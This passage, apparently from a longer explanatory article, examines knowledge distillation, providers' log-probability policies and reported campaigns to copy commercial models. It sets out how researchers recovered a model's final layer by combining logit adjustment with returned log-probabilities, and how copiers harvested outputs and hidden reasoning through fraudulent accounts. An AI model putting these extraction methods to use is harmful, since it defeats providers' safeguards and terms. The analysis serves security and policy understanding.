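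Soft targets on the reasoning gave the best classification scores, which kept improving with more data while the text-trained students' scores levelled off. Pruning had cut the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 83.61 to 40.30, and training on the reasoning with either kind of target recovered part of the drop. But with the largest datasets, the student trained on the text of the reasoning overtook the one trained on the teacher's distributions on MMLU.

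Soft targets on the labels alone gave the least reliable results of the four, and those students lost more general knowledge as the dataset grew. So a full distribution over the label alone helped less than the text of the reasoning behind it, as the earlier argument about long traces suggests.

The students differed in which weights they updated as well as in their targets. The text-trained students updated only small LoRA adapters, while the soft-target students updated all their transformer layers. Ghita and colleagues suspect that the adapters' limited capacity held the text-trained students back.

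They also ran both methods on the unpruned teacher and scored each result by its agreement with the teacher's original labels, where 1 is perfect. Soft targets scored 0.85 and the adapters 0.71. But a model learning from its own distributions on identical inputs starts with a loss of zero, so its score should have stayed at 1. Some other difference, perhaps between the training and testing prompts, probably lowered the soft-target score and may have lowered the adapter score too.

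### Llama 4, Arcee and Ministral

Meta trained Llama 4 Maverick with a much larger teacher, Behemoth. Maverick uses 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token, and Behemoth uses 288 billion of nearly 2 trillion. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) describes "codistillation", in which the student learns during pre-training from a teacher that is itself still in training. A model in training already computes its next-token distribution at every position to calculate its loss, so Meta could get most of the distributions for Maverick with little extra computation. Meta ran Behemoth separately only for new text added to the student's dataset.

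The loss combined hard and soft targets, with weights that changed during training on a schedule Meta did not give. One plausible reason to vary them is that an unfinished teacher predicts poorly at first. Meta claimed "substantial quality improvements" but published neither figures nor a comparison with a Maverick trained on text alone. DeepLearning.AI's summary, *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, lists the distillation details as undisclosed.

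Arcee AI sells small models and helps businesses build their own, so its results are a vendor's claims about its own method. *DistillKit v0.1 by Arcee Labs* compares three ways of training a 1.5B Qwen2 student on 200,000 examples from a public dataset: ordinary fine-tuning, fine-tuning plus a 7B teacher's distributions, and fine-tuning plus the teacher's hidden states. Both forms of distillation beat ordinary fine-tuning on three of the four benchmarks Arcee discusses, and all three students did about equally well on the fourth, GPQA. Distributions beat hidden states on most benchmarks, which agrees with NVIDIA's result for a student that wasn't cut out of its teacher. Arcee showed the scores only in charts and warned that the real differences were likely to be smaller. The teacher didn't write the training text, so this test has the same limitation as the one by Li and colleagues.

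Arcee AI later distilled DeepSeek-V3, whose weights are public, into a 10B and a 32B model. *Virtuoso-Lite & Virtuoso-Medium-v2* reports that the company saved the teacher's logits for more than 5 billion tokens and distilled the 10B student from 1.1 billion of them. Complete distributions for 1.1 billion tokens would take about 140 terabytes with a vocabulary the size of Llama 3's, based on Anshumann and colleagues' storage estimate, and a small company can afford that much storage. Arcee gave the students DeepSeek's vocabulary for the distillation and restored their original vocabularies afterwards. It claims that its distillation approach is especially good for maths and code, but it published no student trained on DeepSeek-V3's text for comparison.

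Mistral compared teachers rather than types of target. *Ministral 3* (2026) reports that a 14B student learned more in pre-training from Mistral Small 3.1 than from the larger and more capable Mistral Medium 3, which agrees with the result of Patiño and colleagues. In post-training, the students benefited from a more capable teacher, Medium 3.1.

### Merging specialists

Most of the labs Hugging Face surveyed in 2026 use on-policy distillation to combine models of the same size. Reinforcement learning on one skill tends to erode skills the model learned earlier, so a lab trains a separate specialist for each domain from the same base model. A single student then learns from all the specialists.

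DeepSeek-V4 used this method with reverse KL as the loss. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash gave the method its usual name, multi-teacher on-policy distillation, and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra used more than ten specialists as teachers. GLM-5 used an earlier version of itself as the teacher, to restore abilities that later training had weakened. In Cursor's Composer 2.5, the model is its own teacher. The teacher copy is given a hint about the desired behaviour, and the student copy learns to behave the same way without it.

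The labs justify these methods by comparing them with reinforcement learning. Hugging Face cites no test in which a lab trained the merged model on the specialists' written answers instead.

### What the developers' choices show

Companies that can choose freely often choose soft targets, in some cases after testing them, which is evidence of a practical benefit. The evidence is weaker for pre-training, where teacher-written text is a less convenient alternative. A teacher can score a whole passage of existing text in one pass, but it has to write new text one token at a time. Having a 27B model write 8 trillion tokens for Gemma 2 9B would have taken far more computing time than having it score them, so Google's decision is only weak evidence about which kind of target would have taught the student more.

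Developers who own the teacher also avoid mismatched tokenizers. Gemma 2's models share one vocabulary, pruned models keep their parent's, and specialists trained from one base model all have the same tokens. Later Minitron-style projects adopted the loss because the first one recommended it, so the choices aren't independent.

The popularity of text-only training is equally weak evidence that distributions add little. The forum post *Thoughts on knowledge distillation* gives a simpler explanation: people wanted to distill the most capable models, which were available only through APIs that returned too few probabilities.

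DeepSeek trained R1's students on text alone, although it had the teacher's weights, and later used its specialist models' distributions to train V4. R1's students had different vocabularies from their teacher, while V4 and its specialists came from the same base model. This pattern suggests that compatibility between teacher and student influences the decision at least as much as any difference in quality. A company copying a closed model also has a student with a different vocabulary and a teacher whose text is easy to collect, but it can't use the teacher's weights.

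## Evidence from commercial APIs: what is withheld and what copiers collect

A copier without the teacher's weights has to work with whatever the provider's API returns. Providers' decisions about log-probabilities have gone back and forth.

### Which log-probabilities the APIs return

GPT-3's API returned the log-probability of each token the model generated, along with those of a few likely alternatives. It also returned log-probabilities for text that customers submitted. On-policy distillation needs a teacher that scores the student's answers token by token, so a trainer could have used GPT-3 as the teacher. The student could have used the same tokens, because GPT-3 shared GPT-2's published vocabulary.

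When GPT-4's chat API launched in 2023, it returned only text. That December, OpenAI brought log-probabilities back for its chat models, at first with up to five alternatives per token and later with up to 20. As of 2025, the large providers differed in the access they gave to log-probabilities.

| Provider | Log-probabilities returned for generated text, as of 2025 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sampled token and up to 20 alternatives for ordinary chat models; none for reasoning models such as o1 |
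| Google | Sampled token and up to 20 alternatives for some Gemini models |
| DeepSeek | Sampled token and up to 20 alternatives for its chat model; none for its reasoning model |
| Anthropic | None |

Providers set these limits model by model and change them at short notice, so the table may not apply to models released in 2026. The limited evidence from 2026 suggests less access. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* reports that most frontier models don't expose logits. In November 2026, OpenAI listed final responses, reasoning summaries and tool interactions as what its users normally see.

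Providers probably withhold some log-probabilities because they hide the model's reasoning. A provider that hides a reasoning trace must also hide its log-probabilities, because the most likely tokens would mostly reveal the trace. It could still return log-probabilities for the visible answer, but these would often be of little use to a copier, because the teacher computes them with the trace as input. Once the teacher has worked out in its trace that 17 × 24 is 408, it gives 408 a probability close to 1 in the answer, so the soft target is almost the same as the hard one. Log-probabilities would add more where the trace left something open, such as the wording of an explanation.

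### Protecting the weights and preventing imitation

Providers have rarely explained their API settings publicly. The best-documented change, in 2024, responded to a threat to model weights and had little to do with imitation.

A language model computes its logits by multiplying its final hidden state, a list of d numbers, by a weight matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. Every list of logits is therefore a weighted sum of the matrix's d columns. If d were 2 in the weather example, any two independent lists of four logits could be combined to produce every other possible list. Someone who collects complete lists for many prefixes can find d by counting how many are independent, and can then work out the matrix up to a change of coordinates.

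In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the whole last layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20 and estimated that recovering the same layer of GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost less than $2,000. The API listed only a few log-probabilities at a time, but it also let customers adjust the scores of chosen tokens, and the researchers used the two features together to work out the remaining log-probabilities. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after the researchers warned them.

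The last layer is a tiny part of a model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, it has about 205 million weights, or one ten-thousandth of a model with 2 trillion. It can't answer a question by itself, but a provider would still worry about someone copying it, because it reveals part of a secret design and might make other attacks easier.

Recovering a layer and imitating a model require different things from an API, so they call for different defences. Recovering a layer takes a few thousand complete, precise lists of log-probabilities. A provider can prevent this by rounding the numbers, or by stopping customers from adjusting scores and reading log-probabilities together, while still returning a short list for each token. An imitator can use short, slightly rounded lists but needs a great deal of text. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, a list of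 16 tokens kept about four-fifths of the gain from full distributions, so a 20-token list that doesn't expose the weights may still give an imitator most of that gain. To slow imitation, a provider has to withdraw the short lists as well.

### What the companies say copiers took

Nearly all the public information about copying comes from companies that say their models were copied. They have commercial reasons to want restrictions on their rivals, and outsiders can't inspect the companies' logs.

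In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges | What Anthropic says it was after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe rewrites of sensitive queries |
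| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Multi-step work with software tools, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Multi-step coding and tool use |

Anthropic's post doesn't mention log-probabilities. Claude's API didn't return any, so the copiers' behaviour can't show whether they would have wanted them. It does show that they considered text alone worth a large and risky effort. According to Anthropic, when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

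These numbers are large compared with those in published distillation work. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges are about 16 times the number of samples DeepSeek used for R1's students, and even DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are 150 times the number of samples s1 needed. An exchange isn't necessarily a training example, though. Anthropic says the copiers also wanted tens of thousands of tasks for reinforcement learning. It gives no measurement of how much any of the three companies' models improved.

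The grading requests are the most relevant to a student trained without the teacher's log-probabilities. Anthropic says that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a rubric, in effect using it as a reward model. If the answers came from DeepSeek's own model, the grades gave that model feedback on its own writing through an interface that returns only text. One grade for a whole answer is a cruder signal than a teacher's log-probabilities, but a copier can get it without training a discriminator.

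Google and OpenAI made similar accusations, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks*. Google reported a single campaign of more than 100,000 requests to Gemini, and OpenAI sent the US Congress a memo accusing DeepSeek of copying American models by disguised methods.

#### Reports from the autumn of 2026

The later reports concern hidden reasoning. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes an effort in July to obtain the protected reasoning of the company's models. The activity peaked on 24 and 25 July with about 16,000 requests from 4,000 users, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026). OpenAI said it had stopped the campaign by 28 July. It also said that people working on behalf of Moonshot AI were behind a "core cluster" of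 the campaign, but CyberScoop noted that it offered no technical evidence for this. OpenAI gave no success rate and didn't identify the targeted models, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*.

On 12 October Anthropic claimed that new safeguards had cut the data harvested from Claude by about 90% to 99%. According to the Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, a Reuters report, this means that copiers extracted 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before. The figure excludes the ordinary answers that the same accounts could collect, and it doesn't measure any student's ability. Anthropic also made the measurement itself, on its own platform. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* points out that such a fall doesn't prove that copiers have given up, and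 that they may have moved to another provider. Anthropic doesn't know how long the safeguards will hold, according to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*.

OpenAI published another post on 20 November, describing an experiment on how much reasoning traces help a student model. None of the press accounts of these three autumn posts mentions log-probabilities. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* quotes Anthropic as saying that the most valuable data for distillers are "transcripts of Claude's reasoning". Providers also seem to consider text the most valuable data to protect, since their safeguards focus on hiding it.

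#### The replies and the critics

In July Moonshot denied creating its Kimi K3 model by distillation, Tom's Hardware reports. Z.ai, which Anthropic accused of trying to distil Claude while developing GLM-5.3, did not immediately respond to Reuters. After US security agencies issued their own warning in September, China's Ministry of Commerce said that the accusations lacked factual and legal grounds and that distillation was a neutral and widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

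Some American critics agree with part of that answer. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* calls distillation an industry standard and the use of closed APIs for it a long-standing grey area. Its American examples are NVIDIA's latest Nemotron models, which learned largely from Chinese open-weight models, and the research institute Ai2's Olmo models, which learned from a mix of open and closed ones. In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026) argues that the US government should impose sanctions for industrial-scale fraud and leave the technique alone. He considers a ban unenforceable because any customer who has a model's output can rearrange it into training data. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) described what the three American companies had found as a contractual violation of their terms of service.

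These objections mostly concern whether copying is wrong or unusual, and don't dispute that it happens. A source that doesn't depend on the providers' logs also supports the claim that their models are being copied. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, job advertisements and company and government documents, as reported in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. The documents describe researchers using American models to answer questions, write code and solve difficult problems, and companies selling software to automate the work. In one case, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had GPT-4o mini translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, according to Clubic's *Privée de puces NVIDIA, la Chine fait travailler ChatGPT et Claude*.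 The training examples were all text, and the student is much larger than any in the controlled comparisons, where the biggest had 3 billion parameters.

Copiers don't always need an account with the provider. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) describes foreign buyers acquiring logs of other people's conversations with American models. Vicuna's developers also used other people's conversations in 2023, which they got from a public website. Ordinary conversation logs contain text but no probabilities, so a provider's log-probability settings don't affect this trade.

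### OpenAI's experiment with reasoning traces

OpenAI's November post, *Combatting adversarial distillation*, reports the most direct test of a provider's restriction. OpenAI wanted to know how much more a student learns from a teacher's exact reasoning than from what an ordinary customer sees. It was concerned that a student trained on harmless coding and defensive security work might pick up skills that also help attackers.

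Every run started from the same pretrained student. One version trained on what users normally see, which OpenAI defined as final responses, reasoning summaries and tool interactions. The other had access to the teacher's exact reasoning traces. Both received supervised fine-tuning (ordinary hard-target training on text), then some reinforcement learning.

After fine-tuning, the student trained on exact traces usually did better. After further training, it was ahead only at the highest amount of compute tested, and the student trained on visible output did better with less, according to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* describes the same result more favourably to OpenAI, as an advantage in cybersecurity benchmarks that persisted "at higher inference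 budgets" after reinforcement learning. The two accounts are compatible if "compute" means the amount the student may use while answering. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, omits the qualification and reports only that the students given exact traces did better.

According to OKDIARIO, the traces clearly helped at first, but later training reversed the benefit at all but the largest budget. This may be because a student trained on full traces learns to reason at length, which helps only when the budget is large enough. A student trained on summaries may reason more briefly and do better at smaller budgets. The press accounts give no scores or margins of error, so a lead at a single budget could also be noise.

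OpenAI concluded that protecting the traces can limit the transfer of cyber-attack capabilities. That is reasonable if the largest thinking budget is the one that matters, since someone planning a serious attack would probably let the model think for as long as it could. The result after fine-tuning would have supported a stronger conclusion. An academic study weakens the case for protecting traces further. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) found that after reinforcement learning, students that had started from user-visible output improved about as much as students given full traces.

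OpenAI's post also reports that automated attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. These rates measure how well the safeguard hides the reasoning. Only the training experiment addresses how much a copier loses when the safeguard works.

Both of OpenAI's students learned from text, one from more informative text than the other, and neither received log-probabilities. The same design would work well for measuring what log-probabilities add, by training the same student model on the same answers with and without a list of 20 alternatives per token and testing it before and after reinforcement learning. The test after reinforcement learning seems essential, given how much that training changed the result for traces.

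### What withholding log-probabilities might cost a copier

A rough calculation illustrates how large the missing factor would have to be to matter, though it is not an estimate of what any company spent. Suppose a copier needs 16 million answers of 2,000 tokens each, as many answers as there were exchanges in Anthropic's February report. At $20 per million output tokens, those 32 billion tokens would cost $640,000.

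If this amount of text would be enough with log-probabilities but the provider withholds them, the copier has to collect more text.

| Text needed without log-probabilities | Answers | Output tokens | Cost of answers | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same amount | 16 million | 32 billion | $640,000 | – |
| Twice as much | 32 million | 64 billion | $1.28 million | $640,000 |
| Ten times as much | 160 million | 320 billion | $6.4 million | $5.76 million |

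No study has measured this factor. The nearest result, from Li and colleagues, suggests a factor of at least two for a 1B student, but the teacher hadn't written the text in that experiment. For a strong student the factor might be close to one, since the advantage of soft targets vanished for the 3B Qwen student in the controlled comparisons. Either factor would matter little to a smaller campaign. On the same assumptions, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would cost $6,000, and ten times as many would cost $60,000.

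The calculation leaves out the cost of the prompts and of training. Training on ten times as much text takes about ten times as much computing, and 320 billion tokens is about 74 times as many as DeepSeek used for each of R1's students. Training a large student on that much text could cost more than buying the answers. A copier can reuse the answers it has paid for, as a former Alibaba engineer explained to Reuters, and that spreads the price over several training runs. But reuse doesn't replace new text, because a second pass over the same answer shows the student the same draws from the teacher and so can't average away the sampling noise.

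List prices may not apply to a fraudulent customer. Anthropic describes accounts that ran on stolen bank cards and API keys, according to Clubic. For such a copier, the number of accounts could matter more than the price. The campaigns in Anthropic's February report averaged about 670 exchanges per account. At that rate, 160 million answers would take about 240,000 accounts, or about a dozen proxy networks the size of one that Anthropic says ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. More traffic also gives the provider more chances to detect a pattern.

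Withholding log-probabilities therefore works best alongside limits on how much text a copier can collect. If bans and rate limits keep a copier to a million answers, needing twice as much text could leave it with too little, whereas a copier that can buy as much text as it likes would only have to pay more.

Returning log-probabilities might help a provider find copiers. Few ordinary customers need 20 alternatives for every token of millions of long answers, so requests for them could be a warning sign. Nobody seems to have tested this.

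### What customers lose

Log-probabilities have uses unrelated to imitation. A company that sorts support messages can accept a label when the model gives it a probability of 0.99 and send the message to a person when the probability is 0.60. A researcher can compare models by their loss on a fixed text, as NVIDIA did with its pruned students, or score a multiple-choice test by the probability of each option.

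Sampling the same prompt repeatedly can recover some of this information. For a token with a probability of 0.70, 100 samples give an estimate with a typical error of 0.046. If a company labels a million messages a day with one-token answers, one answer per message costs $20 a day at the price used above, and 100 answers per message cost $2,000, before counting the prompts. The extra samples would add about $720,000 a year, more than the extra $640,000 that the copier in the example pays if it needs twice as much text. The company would more likely take fewer samples, or ask the model how sure it is and accept a less reliable figure.

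This comparison depends on invented workloads, but it shows a real asymmetry. The customer wants the exact probability of one token after one prefix, which is expensive to estimate by sampling. The copier wants a student that is right on average across many similar prefixes, so it can pool evidence from a huge amount of text. Withholding log-probabilities could therefore multiply an honest customer's costs on the affected task by 100 and a copier's costs by two or less.

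O'Shei raises a related objection, that customers who rely on reasoning traces pay for the reasoning tokens and need them to follow what an autonomous system is doing. He argues that a trace often gives the first sign that a process is going wrong, and that hiding it lets a bad process run longer. His argument doesn't depend on how much traces help a copier, so a provider could accept it and still decide that the risk of copying is greater.

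Anthropic's October measures had drawbacks for both its customers and the company. Clubic reports that since 24 September Anthropic has charged for some requests that its filters block, even when Claude produced no answer, and that several developers had to change their software to fit the new limits on reasoning traces. Anthropic puts the rate of false alarms below 0.1%, which could still mean as many as 1,000 wrongly blocked requests a day for a customer who sends a million legitimate ones. Anthropic also says that it gave up revenue on trillions of tokens.

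*The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Haghifam and colleagues, 2026) treats this tension as a game in which the provider must keep its model useful while the student adapts to whatever the provider does. The outputs that make a model more useful can also make it easier to imitate. On this view, log-probabilities may be one of the easier outputs to withhold, because most chatbot users never look at them. But for customers who build classifiers and tests, they can be much of the reason to use the API.

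### Open-weight teachers

When a model's weights are public, anyone with enough hardware can compute its full distributions regardless of API restrictions, as Arcee AI did with DeepSeek-V3. A developer who wants soft targets can therefore choose an open teacher instead of a closed one, though the open teacher may be weaker.

Copying can also give others approximate access to a closed teacher's distributions. Anthropic's claim about Z.ai concerns GLM-5.3, an open-weight model. If the claim is right, GLM-5.3 learned some of Claude's abilities from text, and anyone can now compute its distributions. These include GLM-5.3's own mistakes, so they are only an estimate of Claude's distributions. But a third developer could train on them without querying Claude, even though Anthropic withholds log-probabilities.

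Restricting log-probabilities can therefore protect only what a closed model does better than the open ones. If an open model is nearly as good at a task, a copier loses little by using it as the teacher instead. The restriction matters most for abilities that only closed models have, and according to Anthropic, copiers targeted those abilities.

### Judging a defence against a stated copier

Whether a restriction works depends on who is trying to copy the model. In *DistillGuard*, Jiang (2026) tested several defences that change what a model's answers contain, and found that their effect depended heavily on the task. One defence affected another kind of task but not code generation. Jiang concluded that such defences don't broadly prevent copying. Withholding log-probabilities probably doesn't either, and its effect is also likely to vary, since log-probabilities should help most where the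 teacher is uncertain and the student is weak.

A useful test would therefore state the task, the number of answers a copier can collect before the provider stops it (the query budget), the amount of text the copier can train on (the data budget), and what the API returns with each answer (the interface). A restriction can look strong under one set of conditions and weak under another, as a few of the copiers above illustrate.

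| Copier | Query budget | What missing log-probabilities would probably change |
|---|---|---|
| Strong student, 1,000 long traces, as with s1 | Tiny | Little, since ten times as many queries would still be easy to get |
| Small student learning new skills, with tight limits on accounts | Limited | Possibly a lot, since it can't make up the difference with more text |
| Large company with thousands of accounts | Very large | A bigger bill and more risk of detection |
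| Buyer of other people's conversations | None needed | Nothing, since the logs contain only text |

The interface needs the most careful description, because "returns log-probabilities" can refer to several services. An API may list alternative tokens for the text it generates, or it may score text supplied by the customer, as GPT-3's API once did. A provider that stopped the first but kept the second might have withdrawn the less valuable service.

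Copiers with text-only access can also do more than fine-tune on the teacher's answers. The cloud company Baseten says in *Distillation without the dark* that it replicated the adversarial method of Ye and colleagues on its own system, training a 4B Qwen3 student from GPT-5.2's answers on eight GPUs. Baseten sells a training service, so it has a reason to make the method look easy. Even so, a defence that assumes copiers will only fine-tune on the teacher's answers relies on an outdated assumption.

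*Countering Model Distillation* (2026), a report from the American policy research institute RAND, argues that technical measures alone are unlikely to change the incentives to copy, even if they substantially raise the cost or lower the quality of the resulting models. On the illustrative figures above, withholding log-probabilities would add between nothing and a few million dollars to what a large campaign pays for answers.
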